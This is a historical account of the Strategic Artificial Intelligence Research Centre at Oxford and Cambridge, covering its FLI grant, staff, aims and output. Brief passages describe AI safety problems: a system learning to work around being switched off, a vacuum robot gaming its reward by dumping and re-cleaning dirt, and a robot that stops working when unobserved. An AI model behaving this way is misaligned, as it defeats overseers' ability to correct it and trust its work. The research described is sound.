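# The Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre of Oxford and Cambridge, 2015–2017

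## What was the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre?

The Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre (SAIRC) was a research programme on the long-term policy, strategy and safety of artificial intelligence (AI). It was a joint programme of two existing institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. It began with a $1.5 million grant that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity then based in Boston, recommended in July 2015.

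SAIRC was a programme inside other institutions rather than a new university department. *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!* (Conn, 2015) reprints a December 2015 notice in which the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) offered three fellowships at the "Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, Future of Humanity Institute". Candidates applied through Oxford's ordinary recruitment site. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who already directed FHI, also directed the centre, and FHI gave him both titles when it announced two of the centre's hires in 2016. An entry in a third-party directory, femtech.health's *Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre AI Hubs*, reads like FHI's own copy and also says that FHI "houses" the centre as a joint initiative with Cambridge.

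### The three institutions

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years, to study what it called big-picture questions for human civilisation. James Martin provided the first money through the Oxford school now named after him, and the institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is the fullest account of FHI, written by one of its researchers, who warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. In its early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and its main subject was the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a major focus after 2010. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety in 2011 and 2012, years before SAIRC existed, which matters for judging what would have happened without the grant. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

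CSER is the younger of the two institutions. It started in 2012, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, until then FHI's administrator, as its founding executive director. Both institutions study existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its long-term potential, but CSER has divided its attention among climate change, disease, warfare and new technology. It still exists, as one of three research centres that Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity describes in *Our Research*.

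Unlike the other two, FLI, founded in 2014, brought AI researchers together and then ran a competition to fund work on keeping AI safe. The physicist Max Tegmark was its president in 2015, and its founders included Jaan Tallinn, who also co-founded Skype. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, funded the competition, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, added to his gift. SAIRC won the competition's only "center grant", FLI's category for awards of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million to set up a research centre on AI policy and forecasting.

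### Why the idea had backers in 2015

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but its chapter on AI kept growing and became a separate book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which was published in 2014 and sold very well. In this literature, a superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Bostrom worried that such a system might be hard to control and might arrive before anyone had worked out what to do about it.

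In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Attendees helped draft a list of research topics, later published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016). FHI contributed to the list through Dewey, who worked there. FLI also issued an open letter calling for work on these topics. More than 8,000 people signed it, including the founders of DeepMind (a London AI laboratory owned by Google) and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Much of the list dealt with near-term matters such as unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, and only its later part covered systems that might surpass people at most mental tasks.

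Musk then pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* attributes his involvement to the breadth of agreement among leading researchers, and quotes a statement in which Musk gives the same reason. The University of Oxford's press release of 1 July 2015, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, puts more weight on Bostrom's book, which Musk and Bill Gates had endorsed. The two explanations are compatible.

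The field that this money reached was tiny. Andrew Critch, a researcher who urged people to apply for the SAIRC fellowships in *AI strategy and policy research positions at FHI (deadline Jan 6)*, counted twelve people in the world, including himself, who studied existential risk from AI full-time. He named all twelve and invited corrections. His count is one insider's tally and leaves out AI researchers who spent about a day a week on the subject. If it was roughly right, three new fellowships would have enlarged the full-time field by about a quarter.

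### What "AI strategy" meant

The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) distinguished two kinds of work in its update for the first quarter of that year. AI safety meant computer science techniques for building safer systems. AI strategy meant understanding how geopolitics, governance structures and strategic trends would affect the development of advanced AI. Put simply, strategy work is about how governments, firms and researchers should act while advanced AI is being developed.

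A typical technical question is whether an operator can repeatedly switch off a learning system without the system learning to work around the interruptions. This is part of the control problem, which is how to make sure that a highly capable AI does what its makers intend. The problem can arise without malice or very advanced machines. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it scores best by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again, which meets the written requirement but leaves the floor dirty.

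A typical strategic question is whether a leading laboratory should publish its methods. Publication lets outsiders check the work, but it helps rivals catch up, and close rivals may be tempted to cut safety work to finish first. Researchers call that pressure race dynamics. Programming alone cannot settle the question, because the answer depends on what competitors would do with the published work.

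Two further terms come from the same discussions. A singleton is a future in which one actor, perhaps a state or a company, holds decisive power, and a multipolar outcome is one in which several actors hold it. The distinction matters to strategists because a policy that makes sense in one case can be useless in the other. For example, a treaty among rivals requires more than one powerful actor. FLI's page on the grant, *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016), lists race dynamics and singleton versus multipolar scenarios among the research areas in the grant application, along with ways AI development might fail and points where someone could usefully intervene.

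Later writers mostly use the term AI governance, a wider name for research on the rules, institutions and norms that shape how people build and use AI. The Future of Humanity Institute also switched to this term, and its *AI Safety Research Fellow* page listed the launch of a Governance of AI Program among the institute's highlights for the last quarter of 2017.

Despite its name, SAIRC did technical as well as strategic work. Conn's notice listed three fellowships. The first was for a computer scientist or mathematician who could improve on existing solutions to the control problem. The second was for a policy analyst who would assess the social and economic effects of future technologies and weigh the options for dealing with them. The third, labelled "AI Strategy", was for someone who would study how technologies that are possible in theory but not yet fully developed might change the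 course of AI.

### The stated purpose

The Future of Life Institute published the applicants' 190-word description of the centre as *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*. The centre would develop policies that governments, industry leaders and others could enact to reduce the risks and increase the benefits of AI in the longer term.

They saw danger both from "bad actors", such as irresponsible governments, and from the unprecedented capability of the technology itself, which could do damage in anybody's hands. They argued that policy has often followed the implementation of powerful technologies, and that catastrophic risks have been the result. Their example was nuclear fission, though they did not give details. The United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968. Because safety strategies for AI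 might take decades to put in place, they argued, people had to develop them before anyone could build a general-purpose system with broadly superhuman abilities.

The applicants' argument requires only that preparation could take longer than the warning the world gets, not a prediction of when superintelligence will arrive. The history of fission again supports their case. Russell and colleagues point out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. They add that the chance of very capable AI does not have to be high to justify a modest research budget, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire.

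The harder premise is that anyone can write useful policy for a machine that does not exist. The applicants promised to "formulate, analyze, and test" regulatory approaches in advance, but the summary does not explain how to test a regulation on a technology nobody has built. Russell and colleagues suggest judging a policy by, among other things, whether compliance can be verified and whether the policy can adapt as circumstances change. The first is especially difficult to judge without knowing what a developer would need to hide. The summary therefore makes a good case for starting early, but a much weaker one for expecting finished policies by the end of a three-year grant.

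The summary also leaves out the technical half of the plan. The University of Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk both announced the award as a grant for "policy and technical research", and the recruitment notice supports this description. Someone who read only the summary would not expect a policy centre to be credited with machine learning papers.

### One centre, several names

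The centre appears under different names in different documents. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed it in a table of awards as the "Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence", and the applicants' summary adds "Policy" to the end. By December 2015 the two universities had changed the word order. That month FHI advertised posts at the "Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre", and Ó hÉigeartaigh shortened this to "Strategic AI Research Centre" in an announcement for FLI, *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* (2015). The acronym SAIRC was in use in 2016. These names all refer to the same body, because Kumar gives the grant title with "Policy" and Bostrom's post as director of the "Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center" a few lines apart, beside the same sum of $1.5 million.

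The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the subject of Ó hÉigeartaigh's announcement, is a separate body. Cambridge led it, and it had its own grant of £10 million over ten years. Its remit included near-term questions such as autonomous weapons. The two centres are easy to confuse because people at CSER developed the Leverhulme proposal and Bostrom led the Leverhulme Centre's Oxford branch.

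Sources also disagree about when SAIRC began. Kumar gives 2015 and Sandberg gives 2016. Both dates are defensible, because FLI announced the award in July 2015 and the fellowships were still open to applicants in the first week of 2016.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference and open letter; Musk pledges $10 million | Future of Life Institute; Ó hÉigeartaigh |
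| 1 July 2015 | Oxford announces the joint grant | University of Oxford |
| September 2015 | Date by which FLI expects most funded projects to have started | Future of Life Institute |
| 8 December 2015 | Notice of three SAIRC fellowships at FHI | Conn |
| April 2016 | Bostrom finishes a paper on openness in AI development | Kumar |
| May 2016 | Workshop in Oxford on the control problem | Kumar |
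| 2016 | FHI hires Miles Brundage and Jan Leike for SAIRC | Future of Humanity Institute |
| February 2017 | Joint Oxford-Cambridge workshop on "bad actors" and AI | Future of Humanity Institute |
| Last quarter of 2017 | FHI launches the Governance of AI Program | Future of Humanity Institute |
| Early 2018 | Report on malicious uses of AI appears | Future of Humanity Institute |
| September 2018 | Three years after the expected start, the longest term FLI planned to fund | Future of Life Institute |

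The centre's end is harder to date than its beginning. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) used the name in its review of 2016, for Brundage's post and for the February workshop. Its update for January to March 2017 mentioned AI policy work at the "Strategic AI Research Centre", the last firm use of the name in FHI's news. That update came about eighteen months before the latest date the grant could have ended, and it does not prove that the centre stopped work that spring. The *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) still listed AI strategy as one of the institute's four research areas, with the same definition.

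The name lasted much longer elsewhere. Kumar's page is dated September 2016, but part of it covers events of 2018. That part describes SAIRC in the present tense, with the Governance of AI Program as the main programme to have grown out of it. FHI's own page about the centre was still up on 7 April 2024, the date of the archived copy that Sandberg cites, nine days before FHI closed.

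## Why was the grant made, and what did the money pay for?

SAIRC's money came from an open competition that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran between January and July 2015. In this first round, FLI had about $6 million of Musk's $10 million to give away. FLI explained in its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) that it wanted to fund research that would otherwise go undone because it was long-term, speculative or outside the mainstream. It expected that proposals well suited to its programme would generally be poor candidates for the American government's science agencies, and vice versa. It also gave priority to work that would help keep AI beneficial even if AI became far more capable than it was in 2015. A centre on the long-term strategy of superintelligence fitted both preferences closely.

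### How the competition worked

FLI offered project grants and larger center grants. A project grant, of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, paid a small group of collaborators to do one focused piece of research. A center grant paid for a research centre, possibly spread across several institutions, that would direct research and fund some of it through subawards, which are parts of a grant that the recipient passes on to other organisations. FLI discouraged subawards in project grants but accepted them in center grants, so one university could hold the money for a joint centre and pay the other.

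Project applicants could work on almost anything that made AI more robust or beneficial, from proving that software meets its specification to forecasting the labour market. Center applicants had to work on AI policy, including forecasting, and FLI gave them three questions to address:

- Which AI policies are worth studying? FLI suggested sorting them by level (global, national or within an organisation), by strictness (compulsory regulation or industry guidelines) and by target (software, hardware, projects or individuals).
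- By what criteria should anyone judge a policy? FLI's candidates included whether outsiders can verify compliance, whether anyone can enforce the policy, how far it reduces risk, whether it stifles useful technology, whether people would adopt it and whether it can adapt over time.
- Which policies come out best against those criteria? FLI expected this question to take up most of the centre's work, and wanted detailed forecasts of how AI development would unfold under different policies.

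To take an invented example, a compulsory national register of large computer clusters might score well on verification, because big clusters are hard to hide, but badly on adoption, because firms might resist it. A voluntary code of conduct might be easier to adopt but harder to verify. The centre would then have to forecast how developers would respond to each, including whether they would move their machines abroad.

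Reviewers rated every proposal on its expected good per dollar, using eight criteria set by FLI: the intellectual merit of the work, the chance of success multiplied by its importance, the likelihood of opening new lines of inquiry, feasibility in the time allowed, the team's qualifications, the grant's value to someone's career, cost-effectiveness, and the likely effect on other researchers and the public. The second matters most for a centre like SAIRC. A project with a one-in-ten chance of success scores higher on this criterion than a certain one if its success would be more than ten times as important, so reviewers could support a policy centre for a technology that might be decades away.

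According to the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) *Grants Timeline* (2015), FLI released the call on 22 January and took initial proposals until 1 March. A center applicant sent a summary of 500 to 1,000 words, a short draft budget, a CV and a list of co-investigators that named the lead at each institution. A panel screened these, and FLI planned to invite full proposals on about 21 March. According to FLI's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), center applicants could expect substantial comments on their first attempt, while project applicants generally could not.

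Full proposals were due on 17 May. Those for a centre could include up to 20 pages describing the research, together with a detailed budget and the names of three referees. Outside experts reviewed the proposals in confidence, and a panel met in late June to decide the final allocations. FLI announced its recommendations on 1 July.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) withheld the reviewers' names, as science funders usually do, but described those in the first round as experts in AI, law and economics, most of them professors and a few from industry. FLI's annual report for 2015, *Making a Difference*, counts 16 reviewers and 300 applicants, who asked for $105 million in total. FLI chose 37 applicants, or about one in eight. The count does not separate centres from projects, so it doesn't show how many rival centres SAIRC beat.

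### What the applicants promised

The published summary of SAIRC is less detailed than these questions. The applicants named governments and industry leaders as the people who would enact policies, which touches on the question of level. They undertook to formulate, analyse and test regulatory approaches, which answers FLI's request to find the best ones. But they named no criteria for judging a policy and did not mention forecasting, although FLI had made it part of the centre's main task. FLI had also asked about AI policy in general, while the applicants proposed to concentrate on the longer term and on systems that exceed human abilities in most fields.

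The summary is probably a poor guide to the whole application, which did cover forecasting. Kumar lists the forecasting of key intervention points among its research areas.

The centre's published technical abstract adds nothing to its lay summary, although FLI asked every finalist for both a summary for laypeople and an abstract suitable for an academic journal. The text under the heading "Technical Abstract" in FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* is word for word the text that FLI had published as the project summary. The applicants may have submitted the same text twice, or FLI may have put the summary under the wrong heading. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's announcement of the award makes the first explanation more likely, because it quotes a sentence from the "Technical Abstract submitted" that also appears in the summary.

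The 20-page description would be more useful, because FLI told applicants that strong proposals would state what they aimed to produce after the first, second and third years, and when. But in August 2015 GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) described FLI's list of summaries and abstracts as everything that could be shared publicly, so nobody outside the process can compare SAIRC's output with a promised schedule. FLI gave its written panel reports to Open Philanthropy, but there is no public explanation of why the panel chose this centre. The best available answer is that the centre fitted the call, had a well-known director and came from two institutes that already worked on the subject.

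### The size of the award

FLI recommended $1.5 million for SAIRC, the top of its range for a center. This was the only center grant and the largest award in the competition. The next largest, $342,727, went to the computer scientist Stuart Russell at Berkeley for research on aligning machines with human values. The two universities announced their award as £1 million, a rounded conversion.

When the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced the winners, it said that it planned to award "about $7 million" in the whole round. It later gave the total as $7.1 million in its annual report and $6.5 million on its programme page. The 37 individual awards in the annual report add up to $6,704,830. FLI does not explain the differences. The higher figures may reflect the money available, since Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's addition come to $7,186,000, but that is a guess. SAIRC's share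 is between 21 and 23 percent, depending on the total used. FLI had expected to spend roughly 20 percent on policy.

FLI recommended $1.5 million for the centre while pushing other applicants to ask for less. It told finalists by email that it expected a much higher success rate for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 projects, and a higher rate still for $100,000 projects. GiveWell thought this pressure might have contributed to the withdrawal of some strong proposals between rounds, though it had not asked those applicants. FLI's advice applied to projects, and centres had their own funding range. FLI published only the recommended sum, so it is unclear whether Bostrom's team had asked for more.

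### Why Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000

The Open Philanthropy Project explains on its copy of the page that it was created by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and the foundation Good Ventures, so GiveWell's account of the grant is also Open Philanthropy's. Open Philanthropy had named risks from AI as a priority in March 2015 and followed FLI's competition from the start. Howie Lempel, a programme officer, read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser. They concluded that with only $6 million FLI would have to reject a number of promising proposals.

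Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI that it planned to recommend at least $1 million. Its staff then attended the panel's meeting in late June, where they concentrated on the proposals whose funding depended on the extra money. They settled on $1,186,000 because that would pay for every proposal the panel had rated among the strongest.

A restriction on Musk's gift made the shortage worse. FLI had to spend his $6 million evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. If it had spent the first year's money on a mixture of short and long projects, part of the second and third years' money would have had no projects to fund once the one-year projects ended. Open Philanthropy's money could cover short projects without leaving that gap, and its staff also persuaded many applicants to spread their work over a longer period. A three-year centre did not create this problem. At $500,000 a year,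 SAIRC would have taken a quarter of Musk's money each year.

Open Philanthropy also considered the wider field. GiveWell called the competition the first set of grants explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety, and worried that rejecting talented applicants would put them off the subject. It acknowledged that some of the projects would probably have found funding elsewhere. It also saw some risk that work in this field would attract attention and so lead to counterproductive regulation, although on balance it expected the opposite. This risk was directly relevant to the centre, whose job was to propose regulation.

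FLI was asking Open Philanthropy for money while also advising it on the quality of the applications. GiveWell found significantly fewer very strong proposals in the first round than FLI's estimate had implied, but it was pleased with the final decisions.

This evidence does not establish that SAIRC was funded because of Open Philanthropy's money. The University of Oxford credited both donors, but the extra money went to proposals that would otherwise have narrowly missed funding, and GiveWell did not say whether the centre was one of them. A year and a half into the work, Open Philanthropy (2017) considered which projects it had been responsible for.

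### The conditions on the money

FLI ran the competition and advised the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which made the grants from a donor-advised fund. Such a fund is an account at a charity, and the charity makes grants from it on the advice of whoever set it up, so FLI's tables list amounts "recommended". Because Oxford was outside the United States, it also had to show that it was equivalent to an American non-profit by providing its founding law or charter, a list of key staff and a signed affidavit. FLI set aside July and August for such checks and planned to release the money on 1 September.

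FLI also capped overhead, the part of a grant that a university takes for general costs such as buildings and administration, at 15 percent. On $1.5 million, the cap allowed at most $225,000 for overhead and left at least $1,275,000 for research. FLI told finalists that, because of this low rate, its grants should pay for as much research as significantly larger ones from the American government. GiveWell reported that some applicants were unsure when or whether to negotiate the limit with their universities.

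The full sum was not guaranteed. Recipients had to report every year, and a review committee would then decide whether to renew each multi-year grant. FLI warned that the committee would probably end some grants, cut others and increase a few. Multi-year awards therefore worked much like a series of one-year grants, with 31 August 2018 as the last possible end date. FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, 89 percent of it on the AI research grants, and described most of these payments in its annual report as first instalments. The arrangement let FLI move money towards successful work, but made it riskier for a university to offer a researcher a three-year contract.

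### What $1.5 million could buy

SAIRC's budget is not public, so this rough calculation is only an illustration to give a sense of scale. It assumes a grant of £1 million spread evenly over three years. The salaries come from *Research position on AI at Future of Humanity Institute*, an advertisement for an FHI research fellow in AI safety that Dewey (2015) posted to a mailing list in April 2015. The job was at Oxford's Grade 7, which then paid £30,434 to £37,394 a year.

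| Step | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| One third of £1 million | £333,333 |
| Overhead at the maximum of 15 percent | £50,000 |
| Left for research | £283,333 |
| Researchers at the bottom of the scale (£30,434), salary only | 9 |
| Researchers at the top of the scale (£37,394), salary only | 7 |

The university also pays pension and national insurance contributions on top of each salary. Assuming these add a quarter, the money would employ six or seven people, with nothing left for travel, events or senior staff. On the same assumption, three researchers at the top of the scale would cost about £140,000 a year, roughly half of what was left after overhead. The other half could have paid for everything else, including Cambridge's part.

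FHI advertised three fellowships in the centre's name in December 2015, and FLI's programme page lists two SAIRC workshops among those its grants funded. One, in Oxford, dealt with the control problem and AI strategy. The other was on policies for responsible AI development and included a session with Open Philanthropy to think up ideas for major funders who wanted to reduce existential risk. FLI ruled out paying for expensive equipment or computing facilities, so most of the money presumably went on people and meetings.

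### Separate grants at Oxford and Cambridge

Three other Oxford projects and two Cambridge projects won FLI grants in the same round. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) describes two of the Oxford awards, to Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt, as grants to FHI. FLI instead listed Cotton-Barratt under the Centre for Effective Altruism, another Oxford organisation.

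| Lead researcher | Institution in FLI's list | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | University of Oxford | The joint centre (SAIRC) | $1,500,000 |
| Owain Evans | University of Oxford | Inferring human values from imperfect human choices | $227,212 |
| Michael Wooldridge | University of Oxford | A code of ethics for AI research | $125,000 |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Centre for Effective Altruism, Oxford | How to divide AI safety work between near and distant problems | $119,670 |
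| Adrian Weller | University of Cambridge | AI systems that police other AI systems | $50,000 |
| Ramana Kumar | University of Cambridge | Formal proofs about systems that modify themselves | $36,750 |

FLI's programme page gives a single list of publications for all 37 awards, so Evans's papers on learning human preferences appear alongside Bostrom's paper on openness. An FLI-funded paper by an FHI researcher could have come from any of several grants. Kumar's page is a more reliable guide to what the centre achieved, because it lists publications under the centre's own award.

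### Ties between the funders and the winners

GiveWell disclosed several personal and professional connections among the people involved. The one closest to SAIRC concerned Daniel Dewey, the FHI researcher who posted the job advertisement. GiveWell described him as highly involved in administering the competition and as one of Open Philanthropy's main contacts for its grant. He was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, a GiveWell analyst who took part in the decision to add money. Beckstead had worked at FHI, was still a research associate there, and was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had submitted two proposals. Five applicants had past or present links with FHI.

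GiveWell presented these as relationships between its own staff and other people. It did not discuss the more obvious difficulty that Dewey, a member of FHI's staff, was helping to run a competition in which FHI's director won the largest award. Dewey had also co-written the research priorities document on which FLI based the programme. In his April post, published between the two application deadlines, he added that FHI hoped "to get more funding for similar positions", but did not say from whom.

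There is no evidence that Dewey, who helped administer the competition, judged the centre's proposal or influenced the panel. Open Philanthropy's staff watched the final meeting and found that decisions were consistently based on quality, without undue favour to either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety field, but they had ties to FHI themselves. The 16 reviewers were the main safeguard, but FLI kept their names confidential, so outsiders cannot check how independent they were. The field had perhaps a dozen full-time researchers, so some overlap between organisers and applicants was hard to avoid. FLI could still have published a rule on who had to stand aside, but there is none in its call for proposals or its answers to applicants' questions.

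## Who worked there, and how did Oxford and Cambridge share the work?

FHI announced two people as SAIRC appointees, Miles Brundage and Jan Leike, both based at Oxford. Nine others at FHI, including Bostrom, did work that FLI listed under the grant, although some had joined the institute before the centre existed. On the Cambridge side, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh helped set up and lead the centre, but CSER did not describe any of the researchers it recruited in 2015 and 2016 as working for SAIRC.

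### The posts FHI advertised

FHI advertised four research posts in a December 2015 notice, which Conn reprinted. Three carried the centre's name, and FHI wanted a different kind of person for each.

For the technical fellowship, FHI wanted someone who understood current research in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, and who knew the universities and companies doing it. The fellow would work on the control problem. Perhaps a dozen people in the world worked full-time on AI safety, so FHI could not realistically require experience in the field. It encouraged people with a very strong background in machine learning or mathematics to apply if they were willing to switch to AI safety.

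The policy fellow might come from economics, political science, another social science or risk analysis. FHI left the strategy fellow's academic background open and asked for outstanding analytical ability. The policy fellow would start from a technology's likely effects and compare ways of responding to them. The strategy fellow would first work out whether a technology that nobody had fully developed was plausible, and then what it would mean for AI. To take an invented example, the strategy fellow might ask whether a far cheaper kind of computer chip is physically possible and how many more countries could then build advanced AI, while the policy fellow might ask whether governments should restrict its sale.

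The European Research Council, not SAIRC, funded the fourth post, through a programme called UnPrEDICT ("Uncertainty and Precaution: Ethical Decisions Involving Catastrophic Threats"). The fellow would develop ways of making decisions about existential risks when nobody knows which model of the risk is correct. AI was one possible application, alongside nuclear weapons, climate change and biotechnology. Someone who studied AI risk at FHI in 2016 could therefore have been working on the European grant rather than for SAIRC.

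Oxford handled the selection. The NZ Herald reported that applicants had to send a writing sample and a research proposal, and that an FHI panel led by Bostrom would interview shortlisted candidates. Bostrom said he was looking for brainpower and for people who could make progress on questions with no established method, adding that "to some extent, you know it when you see it." FHI had 11 full-time researchers at the time, so three fellows would have increased its research staff by about a quarter.

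### Jan Leike and Miles Brundage

By the summer of 2016, FHI had filled the technical and policy fellowships, hiring Leike as Machine Learning Research Fellow and Brundage as Policy Research Fellow, "both as part of the Strategic AI Research Center" (Future of Humanity Institute, 2016).

Leike had written his doctoral dissertation on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, his main project was a collaboration with DeepMind and OpenAI, an American AI laboratory, on what a system might do when its reward becomes rare or disappears because nobody is overseeing it. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points only while its owner is watching might stop cleaning when the owner leaves. Leike also worked with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind on how different learning methods react when the reward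 itself changes, which they called the "Jekyll-and-Hyde problem".

Leike represented SAIRC at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in New York, where he won the prize for best student paper. He had written the paper with his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, and two others, so it was probably more a product of his doctorate than of his work at the centre.

He was SAIRC's technical fellow for less than a year. Applications for the post closed in January 2016, and the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*, written around January 2017, recorded that he had moved to DeepMind while remaining an FHI research associate.

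Brundage was still a PhD candidate at Arizona State University when the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) appointed him, although it had advertised the posts as postdoctoral. He began with two projects. In the first, he investigated whether formal models and simulations could help people compare AI policies. This means writing the choices open to developers and governments as mathematical rules and running them on a computer to see what follows. By the end of 2016 he had a game-theoretic model of openness in AI development and was turning it into a simulation. In the second, he organised a workshop where people involved in AI would consider how well different policies held up across several possible futures. FHI reported that he ran it in the spring of 2017.

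These projects make the applicants' promise to test policies in advance somewhat more concrete. A simulation can show that a policy fails under given assumptions, and a scenario workshop can expose assumptions that its designers overlooked, but neither can show that the assumptions are right.

Brundage also worked with Bostrom on the properties that good AI governance should have. They looked for commitments that AI developers could make early and that would do good in many circumstances.

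Unlike Leike, Brundage was still at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in the autumn of 2017. FHI reported that on 11 September he spoke to a group of British parliamentarians interested in AI. It is harder to tell whether SAIRC's grant was paying him by then, because FHI had received roughly £1.7 million from Open Philanthropy in the first quarter of 2017 and its autumn update no longer mentioned the centre.

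### Did anyone fill the strategy fellowship?

There is no evidence that anyone became a strategy fellow. FHI's summer update named only Leike and Brundage as SAIRC appointees. The Annual Review 2016 added Piers Millett, a specialist in biotechnology policy, Carrick Flynn as Research Project Manager, and two philosophers whom FHI recruited to start an institute for effective altruism. It did not describe any of them as a strategy fellow.

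Flynn is the closest candidate. According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), in the third quarter of 2016 he was working with Bostrom and the Yale political scientist Allan Dafoe on a paper about cooperation and governance in AI development, and helping Dafoe set up a research group on the global politics of AI. But FHI gave Flynn a different title and did not mention SAIRC when it recorded his appointment. His other project was on space law, whereas the advertised fellow would have assessed the plausibility of future technologies.

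FHI also wrote in its review that it was recruiting "a leading international relations specialist" from a top American university to strengthen its AI strategy work in 2017. The description fits Dafoe, who took a sabbatical from Yale that year to work with the institute. The recruitment suggests that FHI still felt short of strategists a year after advertising the fellowship.

FHI most likely left the post vacant or divided its duties among people with other titles. But the review does not identify a fellow for the European programme either, so FHI may not have labelled every appointment by its funding source.

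### Who else worked under the grant?

FLI's page on the grant, published by Kumar, names ten people, including Bostrom but not Brundage or Leike. Timing may explain their absence, since the publications and the dated workshop on the page are from April and May 2016, about when the fellows were arriving. The table combines that page with FHI's announcement of the two hires and a CSER notice from December 2015.

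| Person | Position | Connection to SAIRC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Director of FHI and SAIRC | Received the grant | Kumar |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Executive Director of CSER | Led the collaboration with Bostrom | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk |
| Miles Brundage | Policy Research Fellow | Appointed to SAIRC | Future of Humanity Institute |
| Jan Leike | Machine Learning Research Fellow | Appointed to SAIRC | Future of Humanity Institute |
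| Toby Ord | FHI researcher | Work on the atomic bomb and on AI arms races | Kumar |
| Stuart Armstrong | FHI research fellow | Paper on interrupting AI systems safely | Kumar |
| Anders Sandberg | FHI researcher | Research agenda on information hazards | Kumar |
| Andrew Snyder-Beattie | FHI researcher | Draft paper on warning shots; technology forecasting | Kumar |
| Niel Bowerman | Assistant director of FHI | Technology forecasting | Kumar |
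| Peter McIntyre | At FHI for a short time | Technology forecasting | Kumar |
| Carrick Flynn | FHI Research Project Manager | Research group on the global politics of AI | Kumar |
| "Ben Livingston" | Probably Ben Levinstein of FHI | Paper on decision theory | Kumar |
| Allan Dafoe | Yale professor and FHI research associate | Paper on policy goals; research group with Flynn | Kumar |

Information hazards are risks that arise when true information spreads. A warning shot is a limited accident or near miss that alerts people to a larger danger. The forecasting project lasted several weeks and dealt mainly with blockchains, the shared digital ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, and what they might mean for security and AI strategy.

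"Ben Livingston" is almost certainly a mistake for Ben Levinstein. Kumar's page lists Livingston as writing a paper on decision theory and logical uncertainty with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies technical AI safety. FHI's review for the same year doesn't mention Livingston, but it records that Levinstein worked with the institute until summer 2016, and that this work led to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper with MIRI researcher Nate Soares. The first name, the institute and the collaborators all match. If the two are the same person, he had already left FHI when FLI listed his paper as an ongoing project in September 2016.

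Being on FLI's list does not prove that the grant paid someone's salary. Armstrong is the clearest case. He had worked at FHI since 2011, and FHI called him a research fellow of the Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning, named after another donor, but the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists Bostrom as the grant recipient for Armstrong's paper. FHI may have used SAIRC money for part of his time, or for travel and meetings, or it may have reported any work on the centre's subject.

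The only other paper that FLI credited to Bostrom's grant in that report was his own on openness. The report also lists a game theory paper that Leike co-wrote with Benya Fallenstein of MIRI, but FLI credited it to Fallenstein's separate grant. The 2016 papers that FLI attributed to SAIRC therefore came from researchers who were at FHI before the centre opened, not from the fellows it hired.

The grant was also large enough that it probably paid for more than two fellows. By the earlier estimate, two researchers at the top of the pay scale would have used only about a third of the money left each year after overhead, and Leike's departure would have reduced the salary bill further. But even if Oxford had kept the whole grant and spread it evenly, the £333,000 a year would have covered only about a quarter of the £1.3 million that FHI expected to spend in 2017. SAIRC could therefore have supported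 several of the people in the table but not the whole institute.

### Who was in charge?

Bostrom was the centre's director, and FLI made the award in his name. The main evidence for shared leadership is a 2015 notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, which described SAIRC as a collaboration "led by Nick Bostrom and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh". Ó hÉigeartaigh published a very similar announcement on FLI's website the same day but left out the words about who led SAIRC.

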